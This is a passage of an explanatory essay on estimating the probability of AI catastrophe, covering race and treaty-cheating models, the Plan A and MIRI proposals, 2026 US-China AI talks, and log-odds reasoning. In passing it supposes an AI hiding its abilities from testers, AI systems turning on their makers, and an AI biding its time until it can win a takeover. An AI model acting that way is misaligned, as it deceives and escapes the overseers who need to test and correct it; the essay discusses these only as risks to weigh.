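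High unconditional estimates can mislead in the opposite direction, by making efforts to reduce the risk seem pointless. Ana's estimate is 99 percent because she considers coordination politically hopeless, but she thinks it would prevent most catastrophes. Someone who knows more about politics than she does might reasonably accept her view of AI and still want to work toward coordination.

### Warnings that change the outcome

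A forecast of AI catastrophe can change the risk it estimates by changing what people do about AI. Suppose Ben publishes his 90 percent estimate and governments take it so seriously that the chance of coordination rises from 10 to 50 percent. The risk then falls to about 55 percent. Ben's estimate is now too high because people believed it, which social scientists call a self-defeating prophecy.

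Ben could try to allow for his own influence. Suppose the chance of coordination is always half of whatever risk he announces, so that announcing 80 percent produces a 40 percent chance. He then needs a number *p* that will still be right after people have reacted to it:

*p* = 0.99 − 0.89 × (*p* / 2).

The solution is about 68.5 percent. If he announces that, coordination has a 34 percent chance, and the risk really is 68.5 percent.

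Other reactions would make any number Ben announces wrong. Suppose governments would certainly coordinate after a warning of 50 percent or more, and certainly not after a lower one. The risk would then be 10 percent if he announced at least 50 percent, and 99 percent if he announced less. He can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional estimates, "99 percent without coordination and 10 percent with it". These stay correct whatever governments do, as long as his announcement affects the risk only by changing how likely coordination is.

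Some people who warn of a bad outcome hope to be wrong about it. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (*Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, 2025) that someone has to say what is happening "and then see how the world responds." According to a review in Astral Codex Ten, his organization thinks the public might be ready to rise up against AI if someone put the case clearly enough.

If states ban superintelligence, nobody will find out whether it would have killed everyone. Supporters could say the ban saved the world, critics could say it stopped harmless research, and the absence of a catastrophe would fit both claims. Evidence about who was right would have to come from elsewhere, such as the behavior of weaker AI systems.

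*AI 2027*, a warning that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, is a scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Semafor describes it as a prediction of what will happen if AI progress "continues unchecked". The following year the group published a plan, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction".

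The later scenario is better read as a plan than as a forecast, as the title of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) suggests. Someone who took both scenarios as forecasts would think the group had become far more hopeful within a year, but Kokotajlo told his interviewer that, all things considered, he still didn't expect people to solve the problems in time.

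A warning could also raise the risk. A government told that superintelligence is close and overwhelmingly powerful may decide to build it before a rival does.

### What coordination causes

Comparing worlds with and without coordination can be misleading, because alarming evidence about AI may be a sign of danger and also a reason for states to agree. Similarly, fires that draw ten fire engines do more damage than fires that draw one because large fires are more destructive and make people call for more engines, not because the engines cause the damage.

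Ord's case for expecting an agreement depends on such a link. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he argued that people who doubt that the United States and China could agree assume the dangers will stay abstract and controversial. If progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible and an agreement more likely. AI may then be especially hard to control more often in worlds where states agree than in worlds where they don't.

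Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world.

| Kind of world | Chance of coordination | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard and alarming incidents are common | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Alignment is easy and alarming incidents are rare | 20% | 5% | 10% |

In this example, coordination halves the risk whether alignment is hard (from 80 to 40 percent) or easy (from 10 to 5 percent). But alignment is hard in 80 percent of the worlds with coordination and only 20 percent of those without it, so the average risk is 33 percent with coordination (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5) and 24 percent without it (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10). Someone who compared only these averages could wrongly conclude that coordination makes catastrophe more likely.

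Measuring the effect of coordination requires changing it while keeping the mix of hard and easy worlds the same. The average risk would be 22.5 percent if every world had coordination and 45 percent if none did. Coordination therefore lowers the risk by 22.5 percentage points, even though the conditional estimate is 9 points higher with coordination than without it.

The error can also make coordination look more effective than it is. Suppose that an agreement has no effect on the risk, but that competent governments are more likely to reach one. The risk is 20 percent under competent governments and 60 percent under careless ones, and each kind is equally likely. If competent governments have a 75 percent chance of agreeing and careless ones a 25 percent chance, the risk is 30 percent in worlds with an agreement and 50 percent in worlds without one, entirely because of the difference in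 governments.

The total-probability formula still gives the right unconditional estimate in all these cases, but it is a mistake to read the difference between its two conditional estimates as the benefit of an agreement. For the same reason, the 68-point gap between Greenblatt's Plans A and E measures the benefit of political will only if alignment is equally hard under both. The claim that a campaign for coordination would be worth the same to Ana and Ben depends on a similar assumption.

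News of an agreement can also move an estimate in two directions at once. Ord uses climate change to separate lowering a risk from learning that it was smaller than feared. The world's emissions are no longer on the worst of the paths that scientists once considered, partly because people acted, and this lowered the risk. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming look less likely without any change in how the climate works.

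A treaty on AI could lower the risk through its requirements, but it could also be a sign that governments have seen something frightening. In the example with hard and easy worlds, the unconditional estimate is 28.5 percent. An observer who learned only that states had agreed should raise it to 33 percent. That observer should still be glad they agreed, because the estimate in the same situation without the agreement should be 66 percent.

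That 66 percent is the average risk without coordination across the worlds in which states would have agreed (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10). Forecasters who want to state the benefit of an agreement can estimate a figure like this directly. They would assume the alignment difficulty and government competence they expect in a world that reaches an agreement, then estimate the risk if that agreement had failed.

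## Whether coordination would lower the risk, and whether to expect it

Competition gives AI developers a reason to cut corners on safety. A company that spends six extra months testing a system may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so each company may take risks that all of them would rather avoid. An agreement to slow down could leave everyone better off if the companies or governments that sign it have good reason to keep it.

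### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score (skill minus precautions) wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that sets *s* at 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

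Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a gain of ε × *s* × *e*/µ. But with *n* teams, the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. That is a loss of ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to cut further once the gain equals the loss, which happens when

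*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*).

If this is more than 1, teams take full precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ set to 1. At that value, the largest possible skill gap between two teams equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
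| Five teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half hostility | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostile teams take more risks than friendly ones, and extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when all the teams know each other's skill, because the leader can then be only as cautious as its lead allows. In a fully hostile race where the top two teams are 0.2 apart in skill, the leader takes precautions of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

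There are exceptions. At half hostility, the teams in the table are safer when they know everyone's skill than when they know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking. When µ is 5, hostility is half, and teams know only their own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

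Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, or agreeing on more precautions than any team would choose alone, all of which are forms of coordination. The model's percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or *e* for the real AI industry. The model also assumes that full precautions remove all the danger. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company with no competitors could take every precaution and still fail. Someone like Carla, who puts the risk at 90 percent with or without coordination, could accept that races make developers careless but think carelessness is a small part of the problem.

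### When breaking an agreement pays

The result about knowledge is a problem for treaties, because inspectors would tell each side a lot about the other. A later model gives a reason to want inspectors anyway. In *Part III* of a study of security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two rival powers that have already agreed to limit AI development. Either could cheat in secret, but once the other notices, the agreement collapses and both race to develop AI.

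Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning a race is worth *U*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. P(doom) here means the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, whether through loss of control, misuse or war. If *W* is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win, then cheating is worth *U* × (1 − P(doom)) × *W*. It pays only if this is greater than 1, so only if

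*W* > 1 / ((1 − P(doom)) × *U*).

With *U* at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 percent, cheating makes sense only if a government thinks its chance of winning is above 74 percent (1 ÷ 1.35), or roughly 3 to 1 odds. If inspectors catch cheating quickly, the cheater gets only a small head start and its chance of winning stays near 50 percent. Information makes this agreement more stable because it reveals who is cheating, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race it reveals who is ahead.

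The two inputs are rough. Aarne and Petrie start from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent. That estimate allows for possible coordination, so they assume that the risk in a race without it would be higher. Their figure of 1.5 for the value of winning relative to the agreement is a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it at 2 to 10, while a government content with its present position would put it near 1.

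The next table gives the chance of winning above which cheating pays.

| Value of winning | P(doom) 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 89% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 2 | 51% | 56% | 67% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 27% | 40% | Never pays |

If winning is worth five times as much as the agreement, even a government that puts P(doom) at 50 percent would cheat for an even chance of victory. Cheating never pays once P(doom) reaches 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33 percent when *U* is 1.5. (The paper prints this cutoff as 1/*U*, which would be 67 percent, but that doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

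Some of the model's assumptions make agreements look more stable than they are. It values defeat by a human rival at 0, although most governments would prefer that to destruction by AI, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. A value of 0.3 would lower the threshold from 74 to 68 percent. The model also assumes that there is no risk of catastrophe if the agreement is kept. A 5 percent risk would by itself lower the threshold from 74 to 70 percent. Finally, a cheater with a huge lead could use part of it for safety work, so "never" is too strong.

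### When governments disagree about the danger

Each government will use its own P(doom) to decide whether to cheat. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 to both sides and that slow inspections would give the first cheater a 70 percent chance of victory. A government that puts P(doom) at 50 percent would gain nothing by cheating, but one that puts it at 1 percent would gain, because it needs only a 67 percent chance of victory to make cheating worthwhile. If everything else is equal, whether the agreement lasts depends on the less worried side.

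The worried government might then break the agreement as well, out of fear that its rival will do so first. By its own estimate, cheating first is worth 0.525 (0.5 × 0.7 × 1.5) and letting the rival cheat first is worth 0.225 (0.5 × 0.3 × 1.5). Both are far worse than the 1 it gets if nobody cheats. But if it thinks the rival is more than about 61 percent likely to cheat, going first is the better bet. For a government with a P(doom) of 10 percent, a suspicion of just over 9 percent would be enough. (This assumes that a government that decides to cheat always manages to do so before its rival.)

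A government with a high P(doom) is more patient with a rival it distrusts, but only up to a point. It also matters whether the rival knows that the government is worried. A government can say it fears AI while privately believing AI is safe, which is one reason to want evidence of danger that both sides can check.

The side that is ahead has less reason to join an agreement. With a P(doom) of 10 percent and an 80 percent chance of winning, a leader would value the race at 1.08 (0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5), slightly more than an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the side that is behind could offer concessions. A leader with a P(doom) of 25 percent wouldn't need any, because it would value the same race at only 0.9.

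### The ozone layer and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a famous case of successful coordination. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have ended nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered. A thinner ozone layer would also have harmed the countries that made the chemicals. Companies could sell substitutes, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In the terms of Aarne and Petrie's model, countries stood to gain hardly more from "winning" than from cooperating.

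AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips, much as a limited number of chemical companies made most of the ozone-destroying gases. But a country might hope to dominate the world with superintelligence, which it could not do with those gases, and no substitute for superintelligence offers the same military advantage without the danger. Scientists had also measured a hole in the ozone layer before governments signed the protocol, whereas nobody can measure an AI takeover in advance.

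Cheating on the Montreal Protocol leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for years. Other researchers linked much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Inspectors looking for a secret AI project would have to rely on other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use and informers.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match because they give their owners power over rivals. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970, and today nine countries have them. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, since many countries also had protection from a nuclear-armed ally. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The treaty slowed the spread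 of nuclear weapons, but it allowed five countries to keep theirs, so it did not end the rivalry between them.

In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo named one similarity and two differences between nuclear weapons and AI. In both cases, a leading power would restrain itself to get a deal. But nuclear weapons seldom endanger the country that owns them, whereas he thinks AI systems could well turn on their makers. A president also can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, but might be able to do so with superintelligence. Both differences give a leading country more reason to restrain itself over AI if its leaders believe in them, although the second would give a leader who wanted to become a dictator less reason to.

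Kokotajlo also compared his plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries were hostile before the war and spied on each other during it, but their staffs constantly discussed what each would do next. He expects an AI agreement to need hundreds of officials on each side working together in this way, rather than one treaty that both governments sign and then carry out separately.

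Arms agreements can also end. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for decades. Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years after it took effect. An agreement on AI might therefore have to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

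None of this gives a base rate for success. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but a fair count would also include the many agreements that governments discussed and never signed.

### Two proposals for an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce it. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers can use to train an AI system:

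- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. The coalition would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (a type of advanced AI chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, the coalition would also restrict some AI research.

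The draft argues that enforcement must be global. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would slow AI development without stopping it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They would move the chips to data centers open to each other's inspectors, then jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

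According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks China would accept a deal partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to put off Washington. Those terms would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as a way to hold the country back.

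Aarne and Petrie's model makes this objection more precise. The leader is the side that may need a concession, but Plan A gives most of the concessions to the side that is behind. The leader would accept only if it thought a race was dangerous enough. Whether Plan A is politically possible therefore depends partly on the P(doom) of American officials, and inspection technology can't change that on its own.

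### Cheating

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a government secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10 percent chance of success because it must both stay hidden and progress fast enough. The group concludes that covert work would not be worth attempting.

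A reader replied that China might benefit even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would still slow America. China's own open projects would have to slow too, but the country that is behind would lose less from a delay and could use the time to catch up. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

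Inspections can also stop some kinds of cheating better than others. Aarne and Petrie consider thorough tests of one chip in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into the supply, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 100 compromised chips, the chance would be under 10 percent. A secret project to train a very powerful model would need many chips, but smuggling out an existing model might require compromising only one device.

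Cheating on an agreement also gets easier over time. If better chips and algorithms eventually allow a university laboratory to train a dangerous system, inspectors will have far too many places to search.

### A delay followed by a jump

An agreement that collapses could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Companies would keep building data centers while its limits held, and could use all of them for unrestricted development once the limits ended. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a restarted race might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as the one the agreement had stopped.

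If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without an agreement, 15 percent with one that holds, and 70 percent after one that collapses, an agreement lowers the overall risk only if its chance of holding is above about 36 percent. If a collapse raised the risk to only 55 percent, a 13 percent chance would be enough. Only the 15 percent comes from Kokotajlo, and the other numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why he wants progress to be reversible. Under Plan A, the United States might build new data centers in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal broke down.

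Chips that block forbidden uses, which Aarne and Petrie also discuss, are another way to limit the jump. If inspectors only monitor how companies use their chips, the companies can switch to forbidden uses the day an agreement ends. Blocking those uses in hardware makes ordinary cheating harder, but a government that got around the controls would have an even bigger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

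### Concentrated power and other costs

Whoever can stop others from building AI has a great deal of power. Aarne and Petrie warn that if every advanced chip needed regular permission from a majority of three governments, two of them could refuse to renew it until the third met their demands. Readers of Astral Codex Ten imagined officials who create shortages for profit, and police who use the hunt for illegal data centers as an excuse to raid whomever they like. Another reader answered that the police could do their job by closing buildings, without detaining people.

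The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" and worry most about how people will use it. They think keeping powerful AI in few hands could help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate the market. Wider access would make society more resilient to misuse but would be dangerous if superintelligence is possible. People who disagree about which danger is greater can't simply compromise, because a policy that reduces one may increase the other.

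The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that its draft agreement could open some paths to authoritarian rule, but argues that the current course opens more. It also expects the agreement to end the United States' lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and deprive people of useful technology. If an agreement prevented an AI takeover but led to permanent tyranny, the result would still be an existential catastrophe.

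Delay would also prolong any other danger that advanced AI might have removed. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carried a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would have ended both threats, a ten-year delay would add about 1 percentage point of risk. That is small compared with the reductions supporters of an agreement hope for, but someone who put the risk from AI at 0.5 percent could reasonably think the delay wasn't worth it.

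### Restraint in 2026

AI companies' restraint in 2026 was mostly voluntary. Some paused parts of their work, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" added to the debate, and companies signed a White House accord that relies on voluntary compliance. A company that pauses can resume when it likes, and it may have to if its rivals keep going. These steps are therefore better evidence that companies are worried than that they will hold back when doing so means losing their lead.

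The United States and China also began to talk about AI. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold their next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government's statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, but they did not agree to slow AI development.

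On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Still, if both governments ran the same test and saw the same alarming result, their estimates of P(doom) might move closer together, which would make a later agreement easier to keep.

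Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Both leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. They were due to meet again in Miami in December.

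Bessent said on November 20 that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Even a binding agreement would do little to slow the development of superintelligence, since a company could build it without giving it any military role.

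American politicians disagree about going further. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Forecasts of government action

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 expert panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, a much smaller step than an international agreement. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

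Forecasters who expected early action pointed to the European Union's new enforcement powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later action thought that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government orders, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

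Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as the forecast event because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast is therefore narrower than "the government will restrict an AI model", which had already happened by mid-June.

The 50 percent can't serve as the chance of coordination in an overall estimate of the risk. The forecasters' event would happen if one government blocked one product for a few months, even if no company changed how it develops AI. Coordination could also happen without that event, for instance if two countries agreed to limit training and never had to block a release. Someone could therefore accept both the panel's 50 percent and the 5 to 20 percent that Kokotajlo and his coauthors give to something like Plan A.

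## How far apart 90 percent and 99 percent are

Ben's estimate is 90 percent rather than Ana's 99 because he has a little hope of coordination. The gap is only 9 percentage points, the same as between 41 and 50 percent. But Ben gives humanity a 10 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which is ten times Ana's 1 percent. Ana's odds of catastrophe are 99 to 1, which is 11 times Ben's 9 to 1.

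### Odds and the strength of evidence

Odds are useful here because evidence multiplies them. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is the chance of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if catastrophe isn't coming. Suppose testers catch an AI system hiding its abilities. Someone thinks this had a 55 percent chance of happening if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 5 percent chance otherwise, so the evidence has a strength of 11. It would move that person from 90 percent to 99. It would also move someone else from 50 to 92 percent, or from 1 to 10.

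Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore takes as much evidence as going from 1 to 10, and slightly more than going from 50 to 90, which takes a strength of 9. Moving someone from 10 to 90 percent would take evidence with a strength of 81, which is less than the 101 needed to get from LeCun's 0.01 percent to 1 percent.

Log-odds turn this multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is called a bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. The last column of the table shows what each estimate becomes if the odds of survival double.

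| Risk of catastrophe | Odds of catastrophe | Log-odds, in bits | Risk after the odds of survival double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 | 81.8% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 | 98.0% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10.0 | 99.8% |

Doubling the odds of survival always lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by one bit. But it lowers a 50 percent risk by almost 17 percentage points, a 90 percent risk by about 8 and a 99 percent risk by only about 1.

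An extreme probability doesn't always come from strong evidence. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts predicting the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. The 10 percent estimate is less extreme, but it is the only one that would require knowing something remarkable about the coin.

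Similarly, the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration would need less further evidence than the skeptics to reach 99 percent, because they started from a more pessimistic comparison. The factor of 11 measures the distance between two estimates, but not how much evidence either person has.

### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

In his 2022 proposal, "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky suggested that people aim to raise humanity's log-odds of survival and measure progress on AI safety by the increase. He thought the chance of survival was so low that it would still round to 0 percent if doubled, which made it hard for people to stay motivated. He called each bit they added to the log-odds a point of dignity. A project that doubles the odds of survival earns one bit whether the risk starts at 99 percent or 99.9 percent, although it lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point in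 the first case and about 0.1 in the second.

*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes three ways to cope with a nearly hopeless goal. People can change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that something will work, which the post calls "hope". They can also change the goal, as Yudkowsky does by aiming to raise the log-odds of survival. Log-odds can rise by any amount, so a small contribution counts as progress even though humanity either survives or doesn't.

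Maximizing the log-odds of survival usually leads to the same actions as maximizing its probability, because anything that raises one raises the other. The two goals can favor different actions if someone averages log-odds over several possible results. Suppose the risk is 99 percent, and a researcher can either double the odds of survival for certain or take a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough that would make survival 50 percent likely. The certain option gains one bit of log-odds, and the gamble gains 0.66 bits on average. But the gamble is much better for humanity, because it raises the chance of survival to 5.9 percent, while the certain option raises it to about 2 percent.

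Gaining one bit also saves about 17 times as many lives in expectation when the risk is 50 percent as when it is 99 percent. Yudkowsky took this into account himself, saying he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent, where effort changes the probability most.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but calls the talk of dying "demotivating and depressing". The phrase "play to your outs" comes from card games, where a losing player plays for the few cards that could still win.

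Yudkowsky warned about a careless version of this strategy, in which people assume their favorite scheme will work because everyone is doomed otherwise. He thought these people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8 percent chance of being real.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

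Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

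If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and his coauthors focused on very low estimates, but they note that the same reasoning lowers very high ones. Suppose an argument gives a 99.9 percent chance of AI catastrophe, has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and would leave a 20 percent risk if it were. The overall risk is about 92 percent (0.9 × 99.9 + 0.1 × 20), and it would be no higher than 92 percent even if the argument gave 100 percent. For the 99.9 percent argument to keep the overall risk above 99 percent, its chance of being flawed would have to be below about 1.1 percent.

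The same doubts would lower an estimate of 90 percent only to 83 percent, but they would raise LeCun's 0.01 percent to about 2 percent, which is 200 times as high. Anyone who uses this reasoning against extreme pessimists should therefore use it against extreme optimists too.

A 1.1 percent chance of a flaw is a hard standard to meet. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors.

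"Probing the Improbable" separates mistakes in calculation from mistakes in a model or in the theory behind it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. They understood the underlying physics but applied it too narrowly.

The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had about 30 steps. The argument was that natural collisions in space would already have destroyed stars if such collisions were dangerous. The accelerator ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

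Arguments about AI usually involve much simpler calculations, although Cappelen et al. and Aarne and Petrie both made small mistakes in theirs. Errors in the theory are a bigger worry, because nobody has observed an AI system far more capable than people. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, each step's chance of being wrong must be below about 0.11 percent to keep the whole argument's chance of being wrong below 1.1 percent.

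Someone could still defend an estimate above 99 percent. If the risk would be 95 percent even without the argument, a 10 percent chance of a flaw leaves the total at 99.4 percent. A second, independent argument for 99.9 percent would also help. If each had a 10 percent chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 1 percent of the time, and the total would be 99.1 percent. But arguments about AI often share assumptions. If two arguments both depend on developers being unable to control what goals an AI learns, both would fail if that assumption were false.

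The correction applies to a probability that comes directly from an argument, before any allowance for mistakes. People who have already made that allowance and still report 99 percent would count the same doubt twice if they lowered it again. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own reasoning could be wrong. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the original 99.9 percent needed no correction would average it with the corrected 92 percent and get about 96 percent.

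They suggest testing a risk argument on the smaller, more common disasters that it also predicts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project that could allow a similar test for AI. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The smaller disasters will show whether those forecasts are any good, but they may reveal little about takeover, because an AI that waited until it was strong enough to win might cause no smaller disasters first.

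### Combining 0.1 percent and 25 percent

A reader who can't tell which experts to trust may want to combine their estimates. When the adversarial collaboration began, the skeptics' median was 0.1 percent and the concerned group's was 25 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 12.6 percent.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds, gives an answer lower by a factor of seven. The two opinions, expressed as odds, are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives about 1 to 55, or 1.8 percent.

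If the skeptics had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the ordinary average would barely have changed, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.06 percent. If they had said zero, the geometric mean would have been zero, whatever the other estimates were.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average partly because it keeps the total probability at 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent. The ordinary average gives each event a third, for a total of 100 percent. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. One reader suggested scaling the results up to 100 percent, but then the estimate for the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

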